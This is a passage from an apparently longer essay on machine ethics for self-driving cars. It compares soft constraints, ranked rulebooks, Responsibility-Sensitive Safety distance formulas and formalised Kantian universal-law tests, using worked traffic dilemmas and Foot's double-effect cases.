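Every verdict in the table repeats a label, so the procedure only ensures that the car will act on the modeller's opinion of pavement driving.

The label also stays the same in every situation, so "mount the pavement" has one value whether the pavement is empty or crowded. A modeller can split it into two actions with different preconditions, but that means drawing the moral distinction by hand. If the planning task's empty action is labelled 0, doing nothing always passes the test. The car may then drive into the cyclist if "doing nothing" means holding its current speed. The principle can forbid actions, but it creates a duty to brake only if the modeller labels every alternative as bad.

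A usable set of driving rules has to depend on things the car can measure and include a way to choose when every option breaks a rule.

### Constraints and costs

Control engineers already have mathematical counterparts for rules and for trade-offs. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from optimal control, a method in which a controller searches for the steering, braking and acceleration that minimise a cost. Their basic example is a car that should follow a path smoothly:

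$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \left| \delta(j+1) - \delta(j) \right|$$

Here *J* is the total cost, *e*(*i*) is the car's distance from the desired path at the *i*-th future moment, and *δ* is the steering angle. The weights *C*₁ and *C*₂ set the priorities. Raising *C*₂ makes the car steer more gently but stray further from its path. Designers could make the controller consequentialist by adding terms for injuries or broken laws. A deontological rule is instead a constraint, so the controller searches only among movements that satisfy it.

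A designer might try to get the same effect by giving a collision a million times the weight of a sharp turn of the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this. When some weights are vastly larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. A huge weight also makes it harder to see that the car should avoid a pedestrian however sharply it has to steer.

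When no movement satisfies every constraint, the mathematical problem has no solution, but the car is still moving. The usual remedy is a *soft constraint*, which holds as long as some movement satisfies it and otherwise turns into a very large penalty. Weights make the penalty larger for some constraints than for others. The controller thus follows rules in ordinary driving and compares penalties in a dilemma, a combination that Gerdes and Thornton call a hybrid framework. Someone who believes that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences would object that the constraint disappears just when it starts to matter, to which the engineers reply that the car must do something.

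One proposal consists of three ranked rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first rule. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding this would break one of the first two. In the worked case, the car would steer into the barrier because the other manoeuvres might hit a cyclist or a pedestrian. It would do so even if the passenger's estimated harm were 0.9 instead of 0.25, since the rules do not mention passengers. Without the barrier, both remaining manoeuvres could break the first rule, which does not distinguish a 0.5 chance of a collision from a 0.1 chance.

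Gerdes and Thornton deliberately leave out injuries. A car's sensors can sort objects into broad classes, with some errors, but their data are a poor basis for predicting who will be hurt and how badly. The two engineers accept that the result will sometimes be worse for society overall, for instance when a car causes heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think the public might accept this in return for clear rules that put human life first.

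Gerdes and Thornton treat traffic law as a cost rather than a hard constraint. Human drivers roll through stop signs, slightly exceed speed limits and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle, so in practice they weigh the law against other aims. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, making the blockage larger for everyone behind. With soft constraints, it passed on the left where the cost of crossing the divider was low, or used the shoulder where the opposite lane was too dangerous. A constraint against hitting other vehicles still kept it out of the way of oncoming traffic. In later work at Stanford, Thornton's *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018) tested speed control for pedestrian crossings on an experimental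 vehicle on a closed course.

### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues make explicit the order of priorities that weights leave implicit. They worked at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, and used the method on its vehicles. A *rule* is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*) ≥ 0 measuring how much *x* violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the time the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking reduces the violation even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

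A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a ranking. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *y* violates more than *x* does. When the ranking is complete, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves down to the next only if they tie, as in alphabetical order. No outcome is infeasible, so if all the options are terrible, the planner picks the least terrible one.

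A rulebook for the worked case could have two rules, "minimise the total risk of injury" and "keep off the pavement". If the risk rule ranks first, the car mounts the pavement, where the risk is lowest, at 0.09. If the pavement rule ranks first, braking and the barrier both comply with it, and the risk rule then selects the barrier, with a risk of 0.20, over braking, with a risk of 0.30. This improves on a bare label because the verdict depends partly on measured quantities and a reader can see which priority produced it.

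The drawback of the alphabetical comparison is that lower rules count only when higher ones tie, and estimated risks almost never tie exactly. If the pavement's risk were 0.199 and the barrier's 0.200, a car with the risk rule on top would still mount the pavement to reduce the risk by 0.001. The scheme therefore works better for rules that a car can fully satisfy, such as staying inside a line, than for probabilities. Designers can reduce this problem by giving two rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum, which Censi and colleagues allow, but this brings back the trade-offs that the ranking was supposed to avoid.

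Their experiment on unavoidable collisions shows that a rule against being at fault can lead a car to choose a faster collision. They tested the planner of a research car, a Renault Zoe, with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. Under a rulebook that counted all collisions equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. Under a rulebook that put avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ahead of avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed.

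Whether that is right is a moral question, and Censi and colleagues do not want engineers to settle it. They argue that rules and priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by national or global regulations after public debate. A rulebook can leave some priorities open. They prove that a manufacturer can then fill the gaps, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore set the top priorities, whatever they are, and leave matters such as comfort to manufacturers.

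### Safe distance and blame by formula

The at-fault rule requires a definition of fault. The company Mobileye has proposed one, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. They begin with five common-sense rules:

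1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Move into another lane only when there is room to do so safely.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to yield it.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

To formalise the first rule, they calculate how far a car must stay behind the one in front. In the worst case they consider, the front car brakes hard while the rear car speeds up for a moment before its driver or computer reacts. The minimum safe distance is

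$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests starting values for a software version of the model.

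| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ᵣ, *v*_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 50 km/h each (13.89 m/s), chosen as an example |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| *a*_accel | Greatest acceleration during the response time | 3.5 m/s² |
| *b*_min | Least braking the rear car must then apply | 4 m/s² |
| *b*_max | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

With these values, the safe distance is 13.89 + 1.75 + 37.80 − 12.06, or about 41.4 metres. The rule of thumb that Intel cites for German city driving gives 25 metres at the same speed. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the rear car might accelerate before it reacts. Without that assumption, the formula gives 26 metres.

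When the gap falls below the safe distance, the situation is "dangerous" and each car has a duty. After the response time, the rear car must brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b*_max. If they collide, a car that failed in its duty is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that always responds this way never hits a front car that keeps to its own limits, because each dangerous period ends with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for movement along the lane in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software with physical motion.

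Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes and junctions, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone complied. This claim is about the results of universal compliance, whereas Kant asks whether everyone could act on the same reason. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the model as a duty to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, with the formula defining where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

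This line moves with the speeds of the cars, unlike a moral label, but people still choose the parameters and thereby distribute risk. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared. Using that figure for *b*_max would lengthen the safe gap to 45.4 metres, and assuming that the front car could stop instantly would lengthen it to 53.4 metres. A cautious value protects people from rare hard braking but slows traffic for everyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since setting them means deciding what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

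The car-following definition of blame can go wrong when a cyclist falls, because the rider may stop more abruptly than *b*_max allows. If designers applied the definition unchanged, the cyclist would have broken the front party's duty and would be responsible for being run over. The model allows designers to avoid this by choosing different parameters for cyclists. For a car at 50 km/h behind a cyclist at 20 km/h, assuming that the cyclist could stop instantly lengthens the safe gap only from 51.5 to 53.4 metres.

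Once the car is too close, the fifth rule applies. Steering into the barrier is itself an accident, and mounting the pavement has a 0.1 chance of causing one, so on a strict reading the car must brake in its lane. This is the riskiest manoeuvre in the worked case. A looser reading would need a limit on the probability of a second accident. One release of *ad-rss-lib*, an open-source version of the model, omits evasive manoeuvres but leaves the car's planner free to attempt them.

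Avoiding responsibility for accidents is also a narrow goal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a zebra crossing. If the pedestrian steps out when an approaching car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, so they conclude that it need not slow down for the waiting pedestrian. Goodall objects to treating freedom from liability as ethical behaviour. The model's defenders can answer that a car which slowed for every waiting pedestrian would block traffic, and that the fifth rule still requires the car to avoid an accident if it can. Even so, a careful driver usually slows down for a child at the kerb, regardless of who would be to blame for a collision.

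### Exceptions

Goodall takes an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a fallen branch blocks the lane on a road with a double yellow line. With no oncoming traffic, a reasonable driver would cross the line to go round the branch, but a car programmed to obey the law would wait until someone cleared it.

The car waits because its rule is *strict*, meaning that it holds without exception. A *defeasible* rule holds unless something defeats it. Soft constraints are defeasible because strong enough competing considerations can outweigh them, and a lower-ranked rule in a rulebook is defeasible because a higher-ranked one can override it. In both cases, crossing the line still counts against the manoeuvre. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) takes another approach. It simulates a self-driving car that must decide whether to cross a full line to let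 an emergency vehicle pass. The car has a separate set of preferences for each legal context. It prefers to keep its lane in the ordinary context and to give way in the emergency context, where crossing the line therefore carries no penalty.

Exceptions can also be part of the rule. A rule for the branch might be "stay in the lane, unless something blocks it, in which case cross the line, unless a vehicle is coming, in which case stop". A programmer must then define "blocks" for a perception system whose detections are never completely certain. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, treat vague terms as matters of degree. Their example is a care robot that should not open the curtains while a patient is undressed, unless the patient is highly distressed. Each garment gets a score, and the patient counts as dressed once the total reaches 0.8, so a sock at 0.12 and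 a hat at 0.11 are not enough. A car could score obstructions this way, but someone would still have to choose the threshold at which a plastic bag or a branch justifies crossing the line.

### Enforcing rules while a system runs

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built software that applies such "unless" rules while a robot is operating (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). It runs alongside the robot's normal control program. One component monitors the situation, another works out which rules apply, and a third sends the robot the required actions, which override its planned ones. People can change the rules without rewriting the control program. The rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements.

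De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software in a scenario where a humanoid robot helps diabetes patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules and revised them after interviewing four academic experts. They then generated 750 test cases with random conditions and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The software gave the expected result in all 750. It took 104 milliseconds at most and 76 on average, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre. For larger rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

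The 750 cases ran on a Turtlebot 4, a small wheeled robot, with simulated sensor readings, and De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot called ARI. No test used a vehicle. The only connection to cars was a published rule set named Autocar, which was used to compare size. An artificial rule set about as large took 15 milliseconds to evaluate. That speed is encouraging for driving, but the software assumes that the robot can reach a stable state before it changes its behaviour, and a car in an emergency may have no such state.

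The perfect score shows that the software carried out the rules correctly, but not that the rules were good. Under one rule, for example, when a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already done so, it asks the patient what to do. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception applies only when all the earlier conditions hold too, so the robot would show the next exercise to a patient who finished every repetition but was in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to keep the robot from interrupting sessions needlessly, and they leave severe problems to its main program. A similar ordering in a car's rules could hide a dangerous gap, and testing the software against the rules would not reveal it.

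### Growing lists and conflicting duties

Rule lists get longer as designers add exceptions. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, any of which might conflict. Censi and colleagues suggest sorting the rules into about a dozen groups, which makes the task manageable because designers can rank whole groups instead of settling each pair.

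Goodall doubts that any list of rules could cover every situation, and particularists would expect endless exceptions. Goodall also warns against applying rules too literally. A car that must never harm a human might refuse to brake before a crash because braking would give its passengers whiplash. Graded violations solve that problem, since whiplash is a much smaller violation than a high-speed collision. They also reduce the need for a complete list, because a car forced to break a rule in an unforeseen situation can still look for the smallest violation. This helps only if the existing rules account for the harms involved. For example, if no rule covered animals, the car could scare a herd of cows to save two seconds.

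Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids conflicts by using only duties that cannot contradict each other. The car works out its duty towards each nearby vehicle separately, and each duty sets an upper limit on its acceleration. Obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them, so the planner never has to rank its duties to different vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this arrangement is fragile. A duty to speed up a little when another vehicle came up fast behind could clash with the duty to brake for the car in front. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. The model therefore leaves that duty out, even though a driver with a clear road ahead and a lorry closing in behind might have good reason to accelerate.

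## Kantian tests of the car's reasons

A rule against driving on the pavement applies equally whether a car is avoiding a fallen cyclist or skipping a traffic jam. Kant held in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a moral judgement must also take account of the agent's reason for acting. He derived all duties from the *categorical imperative*, a command that binds every rational agent regardless of what that agent wants, and he stated it in several ways.

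### Universal law and humanity

A *maxim* is an action together with the agent's reason for doing it. Under Kant's *formula of universal law*, an agent may act only on a maxim that the agent can at the same time will as a law for everyone. In a closely related version, Kant requires people to act as if their maxim were to become, through their will, a "universal law of nature".

The *formula of humanity*, as Sanwoolu (2025) quotes it in *Kantian deontology for AI*, requires one to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, "always at the same time as an end and never simply as a means". A passenger may use a taxi driver as a means of getting home because the driver has agreed to it for a fare. A passenger who promises to pay and then runs off treats the driver simply as a means.

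To apply the formula of universal law, an agent checks for a contradiction in a world where everyone acts on the maxim. "Will" in the formula does not mean "want". Kant's best-known example is someone who borrows money on a promise they do not mean to keep. If everyone short of money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction makes a maxim fail. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if universal adoption would make the action impossible. This rules out false promises but not killing, which would still be possible if everyone adopted the maxim. On the practical reading, defended by Christine Korsgaard, a maxim fails if universal adoption would stop the action from achieving its purpose.

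The practical reading makes it especially clear why the test applies to a maxim rather than to a movement. Mounting the pavement to avoid a cyclist and mounting it to get past a queue are different maxims, so the test may give them different verdicts. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, makes the same point by comparing a murderer who cuts a rival with a surgeon who cuts a willing patient. A rule against causing harm forbids both unless someone adds an exception for surgery. Olson argues, without giving a formal proof, that the surgeon's maxim passes because cutting willing patients would still save their lives if every surgeon did it.

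### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

Olson's system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, is a formal language with rules for deriving verdicts on maxims. It starts from a maxim that somebody has already formulated and a set of facts about the world, Γ, none of which is a moral judgement. In Olson's main example, Karli needs money to travel and considers making a false promise to repay her friend Jan. Her maxim has two parts, what she does and what she does it for:

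$$M = \text{For}\big(\text{Does}(karli,\ falsePromise(jan)),\ \text{HasTravelMoney}(karli)\big)$$

The next step turns the maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. The agent and anything named in the purpose become "every", while anything named only in the action becomes "some":

$$UL(M) = \forall a_1\ \big(\text{Wills}(a_1, \text{HasTravelMoney}(a_1)) \rightarrow \exists a_2\ \text{Does}(a_1, falsePromise(a_2))\big)$$

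In words, everyone who is set on having travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The test then supposes that Karli wills this law and her own maxim together:

$$\text{Perm}(M) \iff \Gamma,\ \text{Wills}(a, UL(M)) \wedge \text{Wills}(a, M) \nvdash \bot$$

Here *a* is the agent. The symbols at the end mean that no contradiction follows, and the maxim is permissible if and only if this holds.

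To find contradictions, Olson adds rules about rational agents. An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it and does not will its opposite. An agent who acts for a purpose is committed to the action being a means to that purpose. The false-promise proof also needs three facts: somebody else wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. Under the universal law, that person makes a false promise, so lenders believe no promises and promising brings in no money. Karli therefore wills both that her promise gets her the money and that it does not, so the maxim fails.

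Olson defines the other two verdicts from permissibility in the usual way, but applies them to an action *φ*₁ done for a purpose *φ*₂:

$$\text{Imp}(\text{For}(\varphi_1, \varphi_2)) = \neg\,\text{Perm}(\text{For}(\varphi_1, \varphi_2))$$

$$\text{Obl}(\text{For}(\varphi_1, \varphi_2)) = \text{Imp}(\text{For}(\neg\varphi_1, \varphi_2))$$

Olson also adds a default, under which a maxim that the system cannot prove permissible counts as impermissible.

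Olson proves two more verdicts. Karli may not murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely, because under the universal law someone else who wants the job would murder her. She also may not gain more leisure by never helping others. The contradiction here concerns her survival rather than her leisure. Everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, and nobody can will anything without being alive, so Karli would be willing both that she is alive and that she is not.

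Kantians use this difference to distinguish two kinds of duty. A contradiction with the maxim's own purpose gives a *perfect* duty, which forbids the action outright. A contradiction with something that every agent must will gives an *imperfect* duty, such as helping some people some of the time. In traffic, never giving a false signal would be a perfect duty, and letting other drivers in now and then would be an imperfect one.

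These proofs contain no built-in moral rules, which is an advance on the labels that Lindner and colleagues attach to actions. But the results depend heavily on the facts supplied to the system, and some of those facts are too strong. Real lenders keep lending although some borrowers default, whereas in Olson's version a single false promise ends all trust. Olson plans to add quantities such as "few" and "most", which driving would certainly need. Missing facts cause the opposite error. Without the fact that lenders must believe a promise, the system would find no contradiction and would permit Karli's maxim. The default would not prevent this, because a maxim counts as permissible when the system finds no contradiction.

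The definition of "obligatory" can also make the same action both forbidden and obligatory. Suppose a car tests whether to flash its headlights to turn a red light green, but neither flashing nor not flashing affects the light. Both maxims contradict the facts even before they are universalised, so both are impermissible. But an action is obligatory if not doing it is impermissible, so flashing is also obligatory. A programmer could prevent this by discarding useless actions before running the test.

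### Other ways to compute the test

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, leave more of the facts to observation. They write an *action plan* as C(*a*) ⇒ₐ A(*a*), meaning that agent *a* takes the reasons C to justify the action A. The plan passes their generalisation condition if

$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big)$$

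The brackets describe a world in which everyone has the plan, the agent's reasons still apply, and the agent acts on them. *P* means that this world is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that the agent can rationally believe that it is.

Suppose a thief steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and the second reason would no longer hold. A driving example is an ambulance that uses its siren whenever this gets it there sooner. If every ambulance did so on every trip, other drivers might learn to ignore sirens. The ethical principle determines only that researchers have to find out whether drivers would do this, which is an empirical question they can look for evidence on.

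McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that this condition rules out only worlds that could not exist. A world where nobody helps anyone would be grim but possible, so refusing to help passes. Olson's third proof covers such cases.

Kim and colleagues add two further conditions. A plan must respect autonomy, roughly meaning that it must be compatible with other people's ethical plans. It must also produce at least as much expected utility as any other plan that passes the other tests. They apply the autonomy condition to a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking is compatible with the following driver's plans because that driver might stop in time, however unlikely that is. Not braking is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, so the car must brake.

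By the same reasoning, the autonomy condition rules out none of the three manoeuvres in the worked case, since none is certain to hurt anyone. If all three plans also generalise, the choice depends only on the utilitarian condition. If only injuries count towards utility, the car must then mount the pavement, which is the manoeuvre with the lowest risk.

Some earlier programs were looser still. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe work by Limarga and colleagues in which an agent that adopts a principle must simulate a world where everybody follows it and consider that world ideal. This standard differs from freedom from contradiction because it requires ranking worlds, which moves the test towards rule utilitarianism, the view that the right rules are those with the best results if everyone follows them.

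Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, stays closer to Kant and runs the test in Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks logical proofs. Singh's maxims consist of circumstances, an act and a goal. Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, given the assumption that nobody believes a statement once everyone utters it falsely. The results differ because only the liar's goal requires deceiving somebody. The system passed all eight of Singh's tests of faithfulness to Kant, while an encoding of a 1976 proposal by Moshe Kroy passed two. Singh wrote the tests and used them while developing the system, which weakens the perfect score as evidence of faithfulness.

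Singh also has Isabelle prove that one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Korsgaard's argument for this conclusion depends on what the murderer believes. Singh enters those beliefs as assumptions, but the proof does not use them. The lie is permissible because nothing in the system is strong enough to prohibit it. Missing facts cause the same weakness in Olson's logic.

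### Cutting into a queue

Suppose a car is considering the maxim "I will cut into a queue in order to save time", and the queue is for a motorway exit. In Olson's notation:

$$M = \text{For}\big(\text{Does}(car,\ cutInto(exit)),\ \text{SavesTime}(car, exit)\big)$$

$$UL(M) = \forall a\,\forall q\ \big(\text{Wills}(a, \text{SavesTime}(a,q)) \rightarrow \text{Does}(a, cutInto(q))\big)$$

The exit queue is part of the maxim's purpose, so it becomes "every queue" in the universal law. The proof requires that all drivers in a queue want to save time in it, and that cutting in saves time only if at least one other driver there is waiting their turn. Under the universal law every driver cuts in, so nobody waits and cutting in saves no time. The car's maxim assumes that cutting in saves time, so it is impermissible. This seems right, because a queue-jumper relies on everyone else to wait.

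The verdict changes if somebody describes the same manoeuvre differently. Singh's three-part form makes this easy to see.

| Maxim | If every driver acted on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into a queue to save time | Nobody waits, so cutting in gains nothing | Impermissible |
| When a passenger needs emergency treatment, cut into a queue to reach hospital in time | A few cars cut in and the rest still wait | Permissible |
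| When my number plate ends in 417, cut into a queue to save time | A few cars cut in and the rest still wait | Permissible |
| Change lanes to save time | Changing lanes still saves time where there is room | Permissible |

All four maxims could describe the same car making the same movement. The emergency is a reasonable excuse, but the number plate is an irrelevant detail that makes the maxim specific enough to pass the test. Philosophers call this problem the tailoring objection. Singh gives an equivalent maxim for lying, "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". The lane-changing maxim passes because it is so general that it leaves out the queue. Olson gives a similar example, in which Karli describes the murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells.

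### Which description to test

Kim and colleagues require the reasons in a plan to be the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. The thief's plan is therefore to take an item from a shop, because the thief's reasoning doesn't depend on the item being a watch. This requirement works better for cars than for people, because engineers can change the number plate in a simulation and run the software again. If the car still cuts in, the plate was never part of its reason.

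The check fails if a designer really has made the plate a condition, perhaps to favour certain customers. The maxim to test is then the designer's, something like "give some cars priority in order to please the people who pay for it". The check is also harder to apply to a neural network, which contains no list of conditions. Kim and colleagues accept this and hold that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must consist of explicit rules.

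Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim, partly to prevent tailoring, and replaces names with variables, so that "Jan" becomes "somebody". This doesn't affect descriptions, so a programmer could still write "a red car saves time" into the purpose as a single property, and only drivers of red cars would then cut in. Singh bars circumstances that already contain the act or the goal, because the logic would otherwise be inconsistent. But "my name is John Doe" contains neither, so the restriction allows it. Singh leaves for future work the question of which circumstances are morally relevant.

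Other philosophers think that no formal restriction can determine which facts belong in a maxim. Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, points out that causing pain is usually wrong, may not be wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment, and is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. The categorical imperative does not determine which of these facts to include. Barbara Herman answers that people learn *rules of moral salience* as they grow up. These rules identify features that need moral attention but do not specify how much weight each one has.

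Sanwoolu prefers an account in which the agent begins with a general maxim, notices something important about the case, revises the maxim and tests it again. Someone who has promised to pay $5,000 might start from "keep promises", recall making the promise under duress, and then test a maxim about promises made under duress. Sanwoolu suggests that language models could do the equivalent, because their attention mechanism weighs each part of a text in relation to the rest. To illustrate this, Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that a man named Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for Harry's maxim. Gemini's first answer was to use the oven even though it wastes energy, which it classified as impossible to universalise. When asked for alternatives, it gave using whatever appliances are available, which it rated as likely to fail, and using the oven because Harry cannot afford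 a better one, which it described as trickier.

McDonald doubted in 2022 that machines could imagine a world where everyone acts on the same plan. Gemini's answers show that they now can, at least in words. But the description problem remains, since Gemini produced three maxims for one case about a loaf of bread and had no way to tell which was Harry's. Attention helps a model work out which words bear on which others, but a model can do that without knowing which facts may excuse an act.

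A car company could combine the better parts of these answers by publishing a list of features that may count as reasons for a manoeuvre, such as a medical emergency or a blocked lane, and testing whether the car's behaviour responds to anything else. The test would show whether the behaviour depended on a number plate. People would still have to write the list, which would require most of the moral judgement.

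### The worked case and the formula of humanity

The purpose also matters when a cyclist has fallen in front of the car. If the purpose is to keep the cyclist unhurt, the maxim of mounting the pavement passes, because fallen cyclists would still be safe if every car in this position did the same. Steering into the barrier passes for the same reason. Braking is harder to classify because it keeps the cyclist unhurt only half the time, and Olson's logic has no probabilities. If the modeller decides that braking does not cause the cyclist to be unhurt, the test forbids braking and permits both manoeuvres that put someone else in danger.

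The pedestrian does not affect these verdicts. If the purpose is instead to keep everyone outside the car unhurt, only steering into the barrier is certain to achieve it. On the same strict view of causes, steering onto the pavement then becomes impermissible too.

The formula of humanity seems to protect the pedestrian more directly than the universal-law formula. Sanwoolu sets it aside because several Kant scholars hold that all the formulas give the same results, and because the universal-law formula demands less of a machine. McDonald thinks the choice of formula matters, and imagines a society where everyone owns an autonomous car and agrees that, when a crash is unavoidable, a car may veer towards a group of pedestrians if they are fewer than its passengers. This rule meets all three of Kim and colleagues' conditions, but McDonald argues that it is still wrong because the cars treat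 bystanders as mere means to saving their passengers.

The agreement does look wrong, but that explanation is doubtful. The passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty, so the car does not need the bystanders and, by a counterfactual test, is probably not using them as a means. McDonald also argues that no current way of sorting facts captures what a person is, or what separates using someone from merely using them, both of which are much harder to identify than a human shape.

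### Whether a machine can have maxims

For Kant, only beings with a will can act on maxims. He wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act "according to the conception of laws". A car that cuts into a queue because its software rated that move highest seems to follow laws only as the rest of nature does. Woodgate and Ajmeri report Chakraborty and Bhuyan's argument that AI cannot truly implement Kantian ethics without free will. Even faultless driving by a car would not be morally good in Kant's sense, because he thought a morally good act must conform to the moral law and also be done for its sake.

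Sanwoolu accepts all this but denies that it rules out the test. A young child who tells the truth because a parent forbids lying is not yet a full moral agent, but the child's conduct still fits a moral principle. Similarly, developers can constrain a car by the formula of universal law without holding the car accountable. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because the test needs a purpose as one of its inputs and the comparison with a child does not settle whose purpose that should be.

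In Kim and colleagues' ambulance example, the agent is the driver or, if the ambulance is autonomous, the designer of its software. A designer has reasons, chooses the policy and can answer for it. The maxim to test might then be "I will program cars to cut into queues in order to save my customers time". If every manufacturer did this, no customer would save any time, so the policy fails. The universal law is also less hypothetical for a manufacturer than for a single driver. A company that installs the rule in a million cars partly creates the world in which everyone follows it, and its engineers can measure the effect on queues.

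*Rightful Machines*, a thesis on machines such as self-driving cars, uses Kant's standard of justice instead of his ethics. Under that standard, an action is just if it "can coexist with the freedom of every other under a universal law". The standard applies to outward conduct, so neither the car nor its designer needs to have had a particular reason for the action.

The designer's policy is hardest to test when nobody chose the car's behaviour. An engineer may want smoother merging and the sales department may want faster journeys than a rival's, while a neural network trained on human driving may learn to cut into queues. If nobody at the company intended this, nobody has a maxim about queues to test. But someone decided to release the car, perhaps without checking how it behaves in queues, and the test can be applied to that person's reason for releasing it.

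## Causing harm, using people and double effect

Many deontologists think the way a harm comes about matters, as well as its severity. They think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that harming someone as a means to an end is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. Both distinctions are relevant when a car swerves around a fallen cyclist and hits a pedestrian. Computer scientists have turned them into tests, most of which delete part of a plan and check what changes.

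### Foot's two distinctions

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, examines the *doctrine of double effect*, which Catholic thinkers used in the abortion debate. It holds that a person may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at as an end or as a means. Foot tests it on two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working to one where a single man is working. In the second, a judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

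Both choices trade one life for five, yet most people think that the driver should turn and that the judge must not frame anyone. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference by pointing out that the judge's plan requires a death and the driver's does not. The driver's plan would still work if the man on the track clung to the tunnel wall and survived, but if the innocent man survived the hanging, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

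Foot once found this explanation convincing but came to prefer another, partly because of a hospital case. Doctors could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient they cannot move. That patient's death would be a side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong. Foot explains all three cases by distinguishing *negative duties*, such as not injuring people, from *positive duties*, such as helping them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict and the driver should do the least injury. The judge and the doctors would injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

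The distinction between doing and allowing differs from the one between means and side effects. In Foot's main sense of "allow", people allow a harm when they could stop a sequence of events already under way and do not. Someone who lets a relative die to get an inheritance allows a death and aims at it, whereas the tram driver kills a man without aiming at his death.

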